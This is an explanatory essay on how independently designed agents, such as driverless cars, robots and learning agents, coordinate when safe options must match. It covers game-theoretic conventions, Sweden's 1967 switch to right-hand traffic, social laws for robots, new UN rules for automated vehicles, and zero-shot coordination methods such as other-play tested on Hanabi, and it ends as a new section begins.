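# How independent agents choose between safe options that only work if they match

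## Why two safe choices can produce a collision

In game theory, agents face a coordination problem when they gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. Drivers face one when they choose a side of the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two friends who want to dine together and like two restaurants equally well. Thomas Schelling studied such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the philosopher David Lewis, drawing on Schelling, used them in 1969 to explain what a social convention is. They now matter to people who build robots, driverless cars and software agents, because machines from different makers meet without any agreement between their makers. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes one such meeting, in which driverless taxis from three companies, a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla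 Cybercab, faced off in the street.

### The passing game

Two agents approach each other head-on along a path wide enough for both. Each moves to its own right or its own left, at the same moment and without any signal. They pass safely if both keep right, and just as safely if both keep left. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up on the same side of the path and collide. Score a safe pass as 1 and a collision as 0, and the passing game has this payoff table, where the first number in each cell goes to the agent choosing the row:

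| | Other keeps right | Other keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on Lewis's theory, uses the same payoffs for the choice of a side of the road.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by switching alone. The passing game has two obvious equilibria, both agents keeping right and both keeping left, which are equally good. In a third, the agents randomise. Suppose the other agent keeps right with probability p. Keeping right then avoids a collision with probability p, and keeping left avoids one with probability 1 − p. These are equal only at p = 1/2, so at any other value an agent has reason to prefer one side. If both agents toss a fair coin, neither can do better by changing alone, but they collide half the time. This equilibrium is fragile, since keeping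 right becomes the better choice even at p = 0.51.

The coin toss is a bad solution, but it is the only equilibrium that involves no arbitrary choice. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that in games of this kind, choosing uniformly at random is the only pair of strategies that depends on neither the names of the options nor the names of the players. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) gives the same result for larger groups that choose once and cannot communicate. To do better than a coin toss, the agents must treat "right" and "left" differently even though the payoffs are the same for both.

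Whether a choice is safe therefore depends on what the partner chooses. The policy "always keep right" is safe with a partner who makes the matching choice and certain to crash with one who doesn't. No policy is safe with every partner. Ballestero and colleagues show that with n options, the highest average payoff an agent can guarantee itself, whatever its partner does, is 1/n, which it gets by choosing at random. In the passing game, that means one safe pass in two on average, whereas "always keep right" guarantees none.

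In games of pure opposition, such as chess or poker, an equilibrium strategy secures a certain payoff whatever the opponent plays, so a developer can build a strong program without knowing whom it will face. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, contrast these games with ones in which choices must match, and illustrate the difference with a driving experiment. They fine-tuned one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described traffic scenes to both. Untuned base models failed to leave the emergency vehicle a clear path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the tuned pair failed in 31 of 40. These were GPT-3.5 models, long since superseded, and the experimenters had taught them opposed rules on purpose, so the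 77.5% failure rate doesn't estimate how often real vehicles would fail. But a more capable model that had learned its own country's rule perfectly would not have fixed the problem, because each model was already following a good rule and the two rules conflicted.

### Left and right, east and west

Whether the agents in the passing game need to do the same thing or different things depends on how one names the options. Let the path run north to south. The northbound agent has east on its right; the southbound agent has west on its right. When both keep to their own right, one is on the east side and the other on the west, and they pass. When both take the east side, they collide. In compass terms the table looks like this:

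| | Southbound takes east | Southbound takes west |
|---|---|---|
| **Northbound takes east** | collision | safe pass |
| **Northbound takes west** | safe pass | collision |

The path and the possible crashes are the same as before. Only the names of the southbound agent's two options have been swapped. When the options are named "own right" and "own left", this is a matching problem, in which the agents are safe if they take the same action. Naming them "east" and "west" makes it a differing problem, which game theorists call anti-coordination, because the agents are then safe only if they take different actions.

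The equivalence holds for any such two-option game when the options have no labels. Ballestero and colleagues compare a game in which two players win by naming the same side of a coin with one in which they win by naming different sides. As long as behaviour does not depend on labels, the two games are equivalent. *Convention for One* treats the two kinds as separate basic games, "correlative" and "complementary", which is reasonable once the options have labels. *NfgTransformer* (2024) is a neural network that turns payoff tables into numerical summaries, built so that the order of the options makes no difference. It produces identical summaries for the coordination game and the anti-coordination game. Without labels, every option in both games fits the same description: the other player has one reply that is good for both players and one that is bad for both. Adding labels is enough to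 distinguish the games.

Real agents do have labels, and a programmer has to pick some. Install "keep to your own right" in two identical robots and they will pass each other all day. Install "take the east side" and they will crash at the first meeting. So advice such as "agents should behave alike" or "agents should be diverse" has no definite meaning for safety until someone states the frame of reference. (The choice of frame can also matter in practice: Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of one language model are better than people at giving matching answers and worse than people at giving different ones.)

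The head-on case is easier because the agents face opposite ways, so a single instruction phrased in terms of each agent's own body, such as "keep right", sends them to opposite sides. A gap wide enough for only one of them is harder, because one must go while the other waits, and an instruction of that kind can't determine who goes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people whose telephone call drops. If both call back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody talks. They could turn this into a matching problem by both following the rule "whoever placed the first call places the second", but this works only because the callers differ in a way both can see. It has been proved that callers with no such difference can't settle who calls.

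### Why identical agents cannot take different roles

A symmetry is a relabelling of options, states or agents that leaves the problem and its payoffs unchanged. For multi-step problems, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) specifies that after the relabelling, every action must lead to the corresponding next states with the same probabilities, give the same observations and earn the same reward. Exchanging left and right for both agents is a symmetry of the passing game, so an agent cannot use the payoffs to choose a side. It needs a tie-breaking rule, which is any rule that selects one of several options that the payoffs do not distinguish.

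Swapping the two agents is also a symmetry, and it causes a separate problem whenever safety requires them to take different roles. For example, suppose two identical robots face each other across the gap that fits only one robot, and each can go or wait.

1. Both run the same deterministic program, that is, one with no coin tosses or other source of chance, and both start in the same internal state.
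2. The scene looks the same from either end, so both receive the same observation.
3. The same program in the same state with the same observation produces the same action and the same new state. Both go, or both wait.
4. Since both have done the same thing, the scene still looks the same from either end, and step 3 applies again.

By induction, the robots act identically forever. Either they both enter the gap and crash, or they both wait and are in deadlock, a state in which every agent waits for another and none can proceed. Letting them talk does not help, because if one transmits "after you", the other transmits the same message at the same instant. Making the program more intelligent does not help either, because the argument does not depend on what the program computes.

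The argument comes from distributed computing. Dana Angluin published it in 1980 for networks of anonymous processors, which have no names or serial numbers and must elect exactly one of themselves leader. Aspnes gives the modern form as a lemma in *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes. If equivalent processors in a deterministic system start in the same state, there is always a run in lockstep in which they stay in the same state, so as soon as one declares itself leader, all its equivalents do too. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, by Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, states Angluin's result precisely: election is impossible in any network that is, in a specific topological sense, a repeated copy of a smaller one, which includes rings whose size is a composite number. Aspnes summarises the result more broadly, as the impossibility of electing a leader in a ring of processors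 without distinct identities. For rings of prime size, later researchers found a method that works if the processors act one at a time. Boldi and colleagues note that election is impossible for two linked processors acting in step, which is the case that matters here.

Dropping any premise of the argument gives the robots a way to avoid the collision. Aspnes points to chance, since two coins may land differently. If each robot tosses a fair coin in every round to decide between going and waiting, and announces the result before moving, the chance that they have still not chosen different roles after k rounds is 1/2ᵏ. This shrinks fast but never reaches zero, and Aspnes shows that no fixed deadline can be guaranteed in general. Distinct identities are a more direct remedy, since both robots can then apply the rule that the lower number goes first. A shared sense of direction also works, because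 "northbound goes first" picks out one robot. Uneven timing is another remedy. Boldi and colleagues observe that two processors can elect a leader if only one of them is active at any given moment, and that in continuous time two machines with random speeds would practically never act at exactly the same instant.

Real vehicles have noisy sensors and uneven clocks, so they hardly ever satisfy the premises exactly. I don't find that very reassuring, because a small difference in arrival time helps only if both agents notice it, agree on who arrived first, and agree on what each should do as a result. That last agreement is again a shared tie-breaking rule.

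In the passing game, symmetry helps when the options are defined as each agent's own right and left. Identical deterministic agents that see the same thing will choose the same side and pass safely. The risk comes from agents that differ, because they may choose different sides.

### How large a majority has to be

Suppose a share q of the agents in some place always keeps right, the rest always keep left, and meetings are random. A clash requires one agent of each kind. The chance that the first keeps right and the second keeps left is q(1 − q), and the reverse case is equally likely, so

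P(clash) = 2q(1 − q).

The formula gives a clash rate of 50% at q = 0.5 and still 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) at q = 0.9. To reduce clashes to about 1% of meetings, the share of right-keepers has to reach 99.5%. At q = 0.9, a left-keeper clashes in nine meetings out of ten, and a right-keeper in one out of ten. The formula assumes that agents meet at random. If all the left-keepers lived on an island and never met a right-keeper, nobody would clash, whatever the value of q.

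So far each agent has had to pick a side. Now let it stop instead. Say that stopping is worth s whatever the other agent does, that a safe pass is still worth 1, and that a crash costs C, so its payoff is −C where the first table had 0. One agent's payoffs are then:

| | Other keeps right | Other keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep right** | 1 | −C |
| **Keep left** | −C | 1 |
| **Stop** | s | s |

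Against a partner who keeps right with probability q, keeping right pays q − (1 − q)C on average. This exceeds s only if

q > (s + C)/(1 + C).

If s = 0.2 and C = 10, stopping is worth a fifth of a safe pass, and a crash is ten times as bad as a safe pass is good. The threshold for keeping right is then 10.2/11, or about 0.93. In the population where 90% keep right, keeping right has an average payoff of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while stopping has a payoff of 0.2, so even an agent that knows the local custom does better to stop. Keeping left beats stopping only when q is below about 0.07, so stopping is the best choice when q is between about 0.07 and 0.93. If C is 100, the threshold for keeping right rises to about 0.992.

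The figures are illustrative, but in general the threshold rises with C. The worse the crash, the closer to unanimous a custom must be before it is worth relying on. The weak point is the constant s, which assumes that a stopped agent cannot be hit and delays nobody. That is often false on a road, and more often in the air. The calculation also covers only partners who keep moving, so it does not show what happens if everyone reasons this way and stops.

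### Conventions, and agents that practise with themselves

A convention is a custom that nearly everyone keeps because the others do. Lewis's 1969 definition is stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it counts a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurrent situation as a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that all conform if at least all but one do, and there must be some incompatible alternative that everyone would have preferred all to follow if at least all but one followed it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

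The clause about an incompatible alternative makes a convention arbitrary. Keeping right qualifies because keeping left would have worked as well. Philosophers have disputed most of the definition's other clauses. Tyler Burge denied that participants need to know an alternative exists, and others have rejected the requirement of common knowledge. It is already a stretch to speak of mutual expectation among machines, so a looser definition will do for them: a convention is a regular choice that each member of a group follows because the others do, where another choice would have worked as well. A tie-breaking rule need not be a convention, since a single agent can have one that nobody else shares.

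Modern training methods produce many such private rules. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Hu and colleagues describe one learner that controls both players and improves both strategies together. *Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions, arbitrary habits that coordinate earlier and later selves, such as always using the same door of the chicken coop in winter to keep one path trodden. Self-play looks to me like the same thing on a larger scale. In the passing game, one training run will settle on keeping right and another on keeping left, depending on chance events early in training. Agents from either run will then pass their own copies without colliding.

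Cross-play means testing an agent with partners from separate training runs or from other developers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes how robots whose self-play training settles at random on swerving left or right will crash half the time when they meet robots from independent runs. This is the formula above at q = 0.5. If J(A, B) is the average score when an agent from run A meets one from run B, then J(A, A) and J(B, B) both equal 1, but J(A, B) is 1 if the runs settled on the same side and 0 if they did not. Self-play testing cannot distinguish these two cases, because both rules earn the same perfect score.

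The agents therefore need something other than the payoffs to align their tie-breaking rules, and there are five main views of what that should be. An authority can set one rule in advance and require every agent to follow it, as with traffic law. Developers can train their agents to avoid arbitrary choices wherever the task allows, so that separately trained agents have fewer choices on which they could differ. Agents with a common background can each pick the option that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point, expecting the other to do the same. A newcomer can watch the agents already on the path and learn their convention. Or the agents can settle the choice when they meet, by signalling, by adjusting to each other's movements, or by randomising until their choices match.

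## The case for one rule fixed in advance

If keeping right and keeping left are equally good, an authority can choose between them by tossing a coin. It must then publish the result and require everyone to follow it. In the passing game, a rule to keep right brings the share of right-keepers close to 100% before the next meeting, and the agents don't have to predict each other, exchange signals or learn from experience. The rule also needs little policing, because a driver who keeps left when everyone else keeps right is likely to crash. An inspector can test one vehicle for compliance without knowing which other vehicles it will meet, which isn't possible with self-play testing.

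States have long used laws to fix in advance which side of the road people must keep to. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, dates the first known law of this kind to Saxony in 1736 and an English one to 1756.

### Sweden changes sides

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 3 September 1967. A first bill to make the change had failed some forty years earlier, and in a 1955 referendum 83% voted to stay on the left. Parliament approved the change in May 1963 by almost six to one. The rest of continental Europe drove on the right, and cross-border traffic was growing fast. Accidents involving Swedish vehicles abroad and foreign vehicles in Sweden were rising even faster, apparently because the rules differed.

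The main danger was the transition. If drivers had switched one by one, the clash formula 2q(1 − q) implies that clashes would have risen to half of all meetings when half the drivers had switched, then fallen. The planners therefore had to move the whole country from one equilibrium to the other at once.

The Swedish authorities made the date of the change part of the rule. Workers put up new signs in advance and covered those that would have misled drivers. The old road markings were yellow, so road crews painted the new ones white, and the authorities told drivers to obey yellow until the day of the change and white afterwards. Crews left the heads off some white arrows until that day. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, the public pamphlet was mainly meant to teach people a new sign with an "H" for *höger* (right) and to tell them the date. The Swedish consultancy Trivector (2015)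 reports that about 90% of the population could learn of the change through the mass media. Campaigners visited isolated, old, ill and disabled people at home, and prepared special material for people who were deaf, had poor sight or did not speak Swedish.

The planners advised against practice. In simulator trials, people who switched from driving on the left to the right and back made more mistakes than people who stayed on the left throughout.

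On the night of the switch, only essential vehicles such as ambulances, buses and taxis could use the roads between 1 and 6 a.m. At 4:50 every vehicle had to stop. Popular Science describes a taxi driver who stopped on the left, checked the road, crossed to the right, stopped again and waited ten minutes before driving on. In Stockholm, where crews had junctions to rebuild, the traffic ban lasted 28 hours.

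Compliance afterwards was high but imperfect. A survey for the government commission in charge found that the average driver had lapsed into left-hand habits at least once. The authorities had planned for such mistakes. To make them less dangerous, they cut the speed limit in towns from 50 to 40 km/h and set a general limit of 60 elsewhere for the first two days, while nearly 150,000 volunteers helped pedestrians at crossings.

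Baldwin reports that in the first two months after the switch, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season and accidents of all kinds were about average. *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (Trafikanalys, 2015) gives official figures of 1,313 road deaths in 1966 and 1,077 in 1967, a fall of 18%, though 1967 includes eight months of left-hand driving. Deaths then rose to 1,262 in 1968 and 1,307 in 1970. The annual totals show that the switch did not cause a disaster, but they don't isolate the effect of right-hand driving on safety, because speed limits, public caution and the amount of traffic were also changing.

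Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, tried to isolate the effect of driving cars designed for the other side of the road. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, but almost all Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic and gives the driver worse blind spots in left-hand traffic. Roesel built a comparison group from other European countries, weighted to match Sweden's accident figures after 1967, when all of them drove on the right in left-hand-drive cars. He then used the group's earlier figures to estimate what Sweden's record would have been before 1967 if it had already driven on the right. He estimated that the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths would have been about 30% lower, and that Sweden would have had over 4,000 fewer road deaths from 1953 to 1966 if it had changed sides sooner. These estimates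 assume that the comparison group would have tracked Sweden as well before 1967 as it did afterwards.

If Roesel is right, either side of the road may have worked equally well in Sweden when people rode horses, but the choice of cars made one side better, and by then the old rule was expensive to change. Planners estimated the cost of switching at 16 million kronor in 1943, 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million in 1967. Still, the worse side was far better than no agreed side, and an authority moved eight million people from one to the other overnight. The evidence supports fixing a rule early, but it also gives a reason to look hard for small differences between the options first.

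### Social laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a Stanford project to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, programmed separately by members of the department. They thought it unrealistic for one person to program all the robots, since robots would come and go. Having the robots negotiate every encounter, or refer it to a central controller, could swamp the system. They instead propose a social law, a set of restrictions that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey. Their first example is keeping to the right of the path.

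One set of laws is designed for robots on a grid of n × n squares, like the aisles of a warehouse. A robot can move to a neighbouring square or stay put, and two robots on one square count as a collision. The robots receive destinations at unpredictable times.

The first law is for robots that cannot sense each other. Every robot must keep moving along a single route that snakes through all the squares and returns to its start. Robots that begin on different squares never collide, because they all advance together. But the law leaves the programmer no choice about how a robot moves, and a robot may have to travel round the whole grid to reach the square next to it. On a 100 × 100 grid, that means up to about 10,000 steps.

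The second law, for robots that can see the squares around them, allows much more freedom. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first, with rows alternating between right and left and columns between down and up. A robot may not enter a junction if another robot reached the junction's edge first. If two arrive at once, the one travelling along a column goes first. The law also limits how often a robot may turn, forbids needless stops, and prescribes a pattern of movement inside each block. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that if there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, they never collide, and a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid can be completed in about t + 2n. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid.

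Giving priority to columns breaks the tie when one robot must go and the other must wait. Because the streets are one-way, only two robots can be about to enter a junction at once, one on a row and one on a column, so the rule always picks exactly one of them to go first.

Finding such laws automatically is harder. In the general model, a social law lists, for each action, the states in which an agent may not take it. Agents may need to travel between certain states, called "focal" states. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, it permits a plan that is certain to take an agent from one to the other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer moves. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete in the number of states, which means it is as hard as any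 problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Finding a law is easier in some cases, such as when an agent's state has a few separate components, like location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component. The time needed then grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. Designers also need to find a law only once, so a slow search may be acceptable. And people can see without any search that a rule like "keep right" works.

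All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open what a few rogue agents could do. Tennenholtz (1998) adds that when agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational to follow. This objection doesn't apply to keeping right, because no agent gains by keeping left when the others keep right. It applies more to a priority rule, because the robot on the row loses time at every tie, and its designer might benefit from a robot that edges forward.

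### Sorting the options like words in a dictionary

The column rule covers one kind of junction. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) describes a lexicographic convention that can break ties in any problem where the agents share a goal. All agents share one ordering of the agents and one ordering of the actions. Each agent finds the optimal joint actions (lists with one action for each agent), sorts them in dictionary order using these orderings, and carries out its own part of the first one.

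Suppose that in the passing game, agent A is ordered before agent B and "right" before "left". With A's action written first, the optimal joint actions are (right, right) and (left, left), in that order. Both agents follow the first, so they keep right. If the same agents meet at a gap wide enough for one, and "go" is ordered before "wait", the optimal joint actions are (go, wait) and (wait, go), in that order. They again follow the first, so A goes and B waits. Identical programs can take different roles here because each agent knows whether it is A or B, whereas Angluin's proof assumes that agents have no such identities.

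Suppose B lists the agents in the wrong order, putting its own action first. In the passing game this does no harm, because (right, right) is still first on the list. At the gap, B now prefers the plan in which B goes, but A goes as well, and they crash. So agents need a shared ordering of actions when their actions must match, and also a shared ordering of agents when their actions must differ.

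For the convention to work without any communication, the following must be common knowledge:

- which agents are taking part, and in what order they rank;
- which actions each agent has, under names that mean the same to everyone, and how those actions rank;
- the situation and its payoffs, so that every agent finds the same set of optimal joint actions;
- the fact that everyone is using this convention.

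The payoffs are the hardest item on this list for real machines. Suppose A's sensors detect a puddle, so A values passing on the right at 0.99 and passing on the left at 1. B's sensors miss the puddle, so B values both at 1. A sees no tie and keeps left, while B sees a tie, breaks it in the agreed way and keeps right. They collide even though both applied the convention correctly. Treating nearly equal options as tied would help in this case, but the agents could still disagree about whether options close to the cut-off count as tied.

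Agents that have not met before are difficult to rank. Registration numbers would provide a ranking if every vehicle could read them. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered numbering their robots and letting them move in turn, but rejected the idea because it was slow and because they wanted robots to be able to join or leave without anyone reprogramming the rest.

### Four cars at a crossroads

Road law mostly avoids numbering vehicles by using their positions. Sweden reversed its basic priority rule on the same day as its side of the road: drivers who had given way to vehicles on their left now had to give way to vehicles on their right. When two cars cross at right angles, exactly one of them is on the other's right, so the rule settles who goes first. With a car on every approach, it fails:

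| Car coming from | Must give way to the car from |
|---|---|
| South | East |
| East | North |
| North | West |
| West | South |

Each driver must yield to another, so if all four obey, none of them can move. Without the car from the west, the rule works again, because the car from the north can go first, followed by the cars from the east and the south. Shoham and Tennenholtz noticed this problem when designing their grid and remarked that simple laws of this kind quickly produce deadlocks.

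When all four approaches are full, every car has another on its right, so "on the right of" doesn't determine which goes first. Boutilier's ordering of agents avoids this problem because it has a first member. A lawmaker can fix the road rule by adding that the car from the north goes first when all four approaches are full. North is as arbitrary as right, but it works just as well. A rule of last resort, such as "the lowest registration number goes first", would prevent cycles among any number of vehicles. As long as the agents can tell each other apart, some further fixed rule can close any gap of this sort.

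In practice, each added rule creates a new boundary that the agents must agree on. Suppose the law requires that the first car to arrive goes first, and that the car from the north goes first if all four arrive together. A car from the south that measures its own arrival as a tenth of a second early will apply the first rule and go. The car from the north may register a four-way tie, apply the second rule and go too. Both have obeyed the law according to their own measurements. A lawmaker can specify how large a lead counts as arriving first, but two sensors' measurements can still fall on opposite sides of that limit. The added rule also helps only if every vehicle has it.

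### What the new rules for automated vehicles settle

Regulators now have an opportunity to write such a last-resort rule for machines. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, but part of the package, the draft UN Regulation No. 185, is taking longer. Under a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

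According to UN News, manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, monitor their vehicles in service and show that their driving systems comply with traffic rules. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Neither account mentions a rule for two automated vehicles with equal priority.

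If automated cars must obey traffic rules, ordinary road law determines which car goes first at a junction. Where that law only requires drivers to give way to traffic from the right, four automated cars arriving together from different directions can all comply and deadlock. Requiring the cars to match a competent human driver doesn't solve the problem either. Human drivers usually break the deadlock by waving or creeping forward, but two manufacturers could each build a good imitation of this and find that the two don't work together.

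The draft regulation also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that normal interaction, such as waiting at an unprotected turn, does not breach this provision, even if other road users have to adjust their speed. A regulator could perhaps call it unreasonable for two vehicles to wait for each other indefinitely, but the provision doesn't determine which of them should move.

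National rules may fill the gap, but they may differ from one another. At a session in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The UN group has requested authority to prepare at least two further rounds of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs lists intermediate drafts for January 2028 or sooner and final ones by January 2029. Either round could easily include a one-sentence rule on which of two automated vehicles goes first, but vehicles from different makers already meet on the road.

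## The case for training agents to avoid arbitrary choices

A published rule needs an authority that can bind every agent. The second view requires less of developers. They agree on how to train their agents rather than on which side the agents will keep to, and the training steers each agent away from any choice that a stranger could not reproduce. It discourages an agent from keeping right because of an accident early in training, but allows it to take the wider side of the path, because a stranger looking at the same path can reach the same answer.

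Researchers call the goal zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a separately trained partner at the first meeting, with no chance to adapt beforehand. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the problem in 2020, asked which learning rule several teams should all use if their agents will meet in situations that nobody can foresee and that the teams cannot discuss with each other. Unlike a traffic code, which needs a provision for each situation, a shared learning rule could cover a junction that no lawmaker had thought of.

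### How self-play creates private conventions

Suppose an agent in training for the passing game keeps right with probability p. Its partner is a copy of itself, so they pass safely with probability p² + (1 − p)². The slope is 4p − 2, positive when p is above 1/2 and negative when p is below it. Training moves p in whichever direction makes a safe pass more likely, so an agent that starts at 0.51 drifts towards always keeping right, and one that starts at 0.49 drifts towards always keeping left. The starting value comes from the random numbers the developer uses to initialise the network, and nothing later in training corrects for it.

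In richer games, private conventions take the form of codes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Off-Belief Learning* with a small two-player game. Alice sees a pet cat or dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and take 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses which pet it is, winning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and takes half a point.

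Agents trained by self-play used the light as a code and scored 10 with their own partners. When the experimenters mixed agents from ten independent runs, about half the pairings scored 10 and the rest −10, because some runs had learned that a lit bulb means "cat" and others that it means "dog". The average was therefore near zero, less than Alice gets by ending the game at once. Removing the wall would have earned 5 points with any partner who could recognise a cat.

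### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues (2020) explain the remedy with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels that both players could use, so the best plan is to choose at random, which earns 1/10 of a point on average.

Now let one of the levers pay 0.9 instead of 1. If both players follow the same plan, the results are:

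| Plan | Chance of a match | Payoff for a match | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1 | 1/9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Choose the lever that pays 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Making one lever worse raises what strangers can earn from 0.1 to 0.9. Yet self-play steers agents away from that lever, because a pair that trains together can always agree on one that pays 1. In an experiment with 30 random seeds, Hu and colleagues found that self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed with strangers, while agents trained with the researchers' method scored 0.9 in both settings.

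The 0.9 lever is useful because it is the only one of its kind, and its payoff hardly matters. Suppose it pays v, and both players choose it with probability x and otherwise pick at random among the other nine. Their average score is vx² + (1 − x)²/9. This curve bends upwards, so its maximum is either at x = 1, where the score is v, or at x = 0, where it is 1/9. Strangers should therefore choose the odd lever if it pays more than 1/9, so even 0.12 would be enough. Partners who had agreed on a lever beforehand would choose one of the other nine and earn 1.

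### Relabelling the partner

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, turns this reasoning into a training objective. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average score when the first agent follows policy π¹ and the second follows π². Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where E stands for the average over symmetries φ, all equally likely, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. A policy of pulling one particular lever among the nine scores badly on this objective, because the relabelled partner usually pulls a different one. The policy "pull the 0.9 lever" stays the same under every relabelling.

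Hu and colleagues prove that a policy's other-play score equals the score of two strangers who each pick a relabelled version of that policy at random. The proof has two steps:

1. Relabelling both agents in the same way leaves the score unchanged, because a symmetry leaves the problem unchanged. So one can apply a second random relabelling, φ₁, to both agents. The score becomes J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁φ₂(π²)), where φ₂ is the relabelling that the partner already had.
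2. Combining φ₁ with a random φ₂ gives a symmetry that is again completely random, whatever φ₁ was. The partner's relabelling is therefore independent of the first agent's, and the average equals that of J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²)) with two independent draws.

Separately trained agents are in this position. If the options have no labels, a training method cannot favour one version of a policy over its relabelled versions, so over many runs it will produce all of them equally often. Other-play finds the policy that scores best under this constraint. Hu and colleagues conclude that if one developer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. However, Treutlein and colleagues later showed that several incompatible policies can tie for the best other-play score, so the method may need a tie-breaking rule.

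The training procedure differs only slightly from ordinary self-play. At the start of each practice game, the program draws a separate random relabelling for each agent and uses it to translate everything that agent sees and does. One agent's "lever 3" may be the other's "lever 7", and the match changes every game. The pair cannot settle on lever 3, because the name no longer refers to the same lever for both.

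### Results in Hanabi

The main test of these methods has been Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The team tries to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Players have a limited supply of hints, and each hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three misplayed cards end the game. Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meaning, which allows many private codes to develop. The colours are interchangeable, so the game has 5! = 120 symmetries.

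In 2020, Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading learning method for Hanabi. They trained twelve agents for each version, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing. Some versions also trained the agent on an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of its own cards was playable.

| Training | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
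|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play agents played almost perfectly with the partners they had trained with, but very badly with partners from other training runs. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and a partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play removed codes that depended on a particular colour, but not codes that treated all colours alike. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which is just as arbitrary but stays the same when colours are swapped. This helps explain why the auxiliary task, which encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards, raised cross-play scores more than other-play did by itself.

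The same team recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with each of two agents. With the best other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and ran out of lives in 45% of games. With a leading self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and ran out of lives in 85%. Different people played the same decks with the two agents, and the other-play agent did better on 15 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. The difference is large, though the sample is small. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so doing well in this narrow kind of cross-play did not make it a good partner for people.

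Nearly all cross-play tests pair agents trained with the same code and different random seeds, whereas real developers write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much this matters for other-play. They trained 176 agents to play Yokai, a game that researchers proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, using 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. They excluded half of the implementations because their agents played too poorly. Among the other eleven, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from their own implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This suggests that other-play can work across such differences, but one team made all the variations, so the test could not show what happens when two companies interpret the same description of the method differently.

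### Doing without a list of symmetries

To use other-play, a developer must first list the symmetries. That is easy for the colours in a card game and much harder for city traffic.

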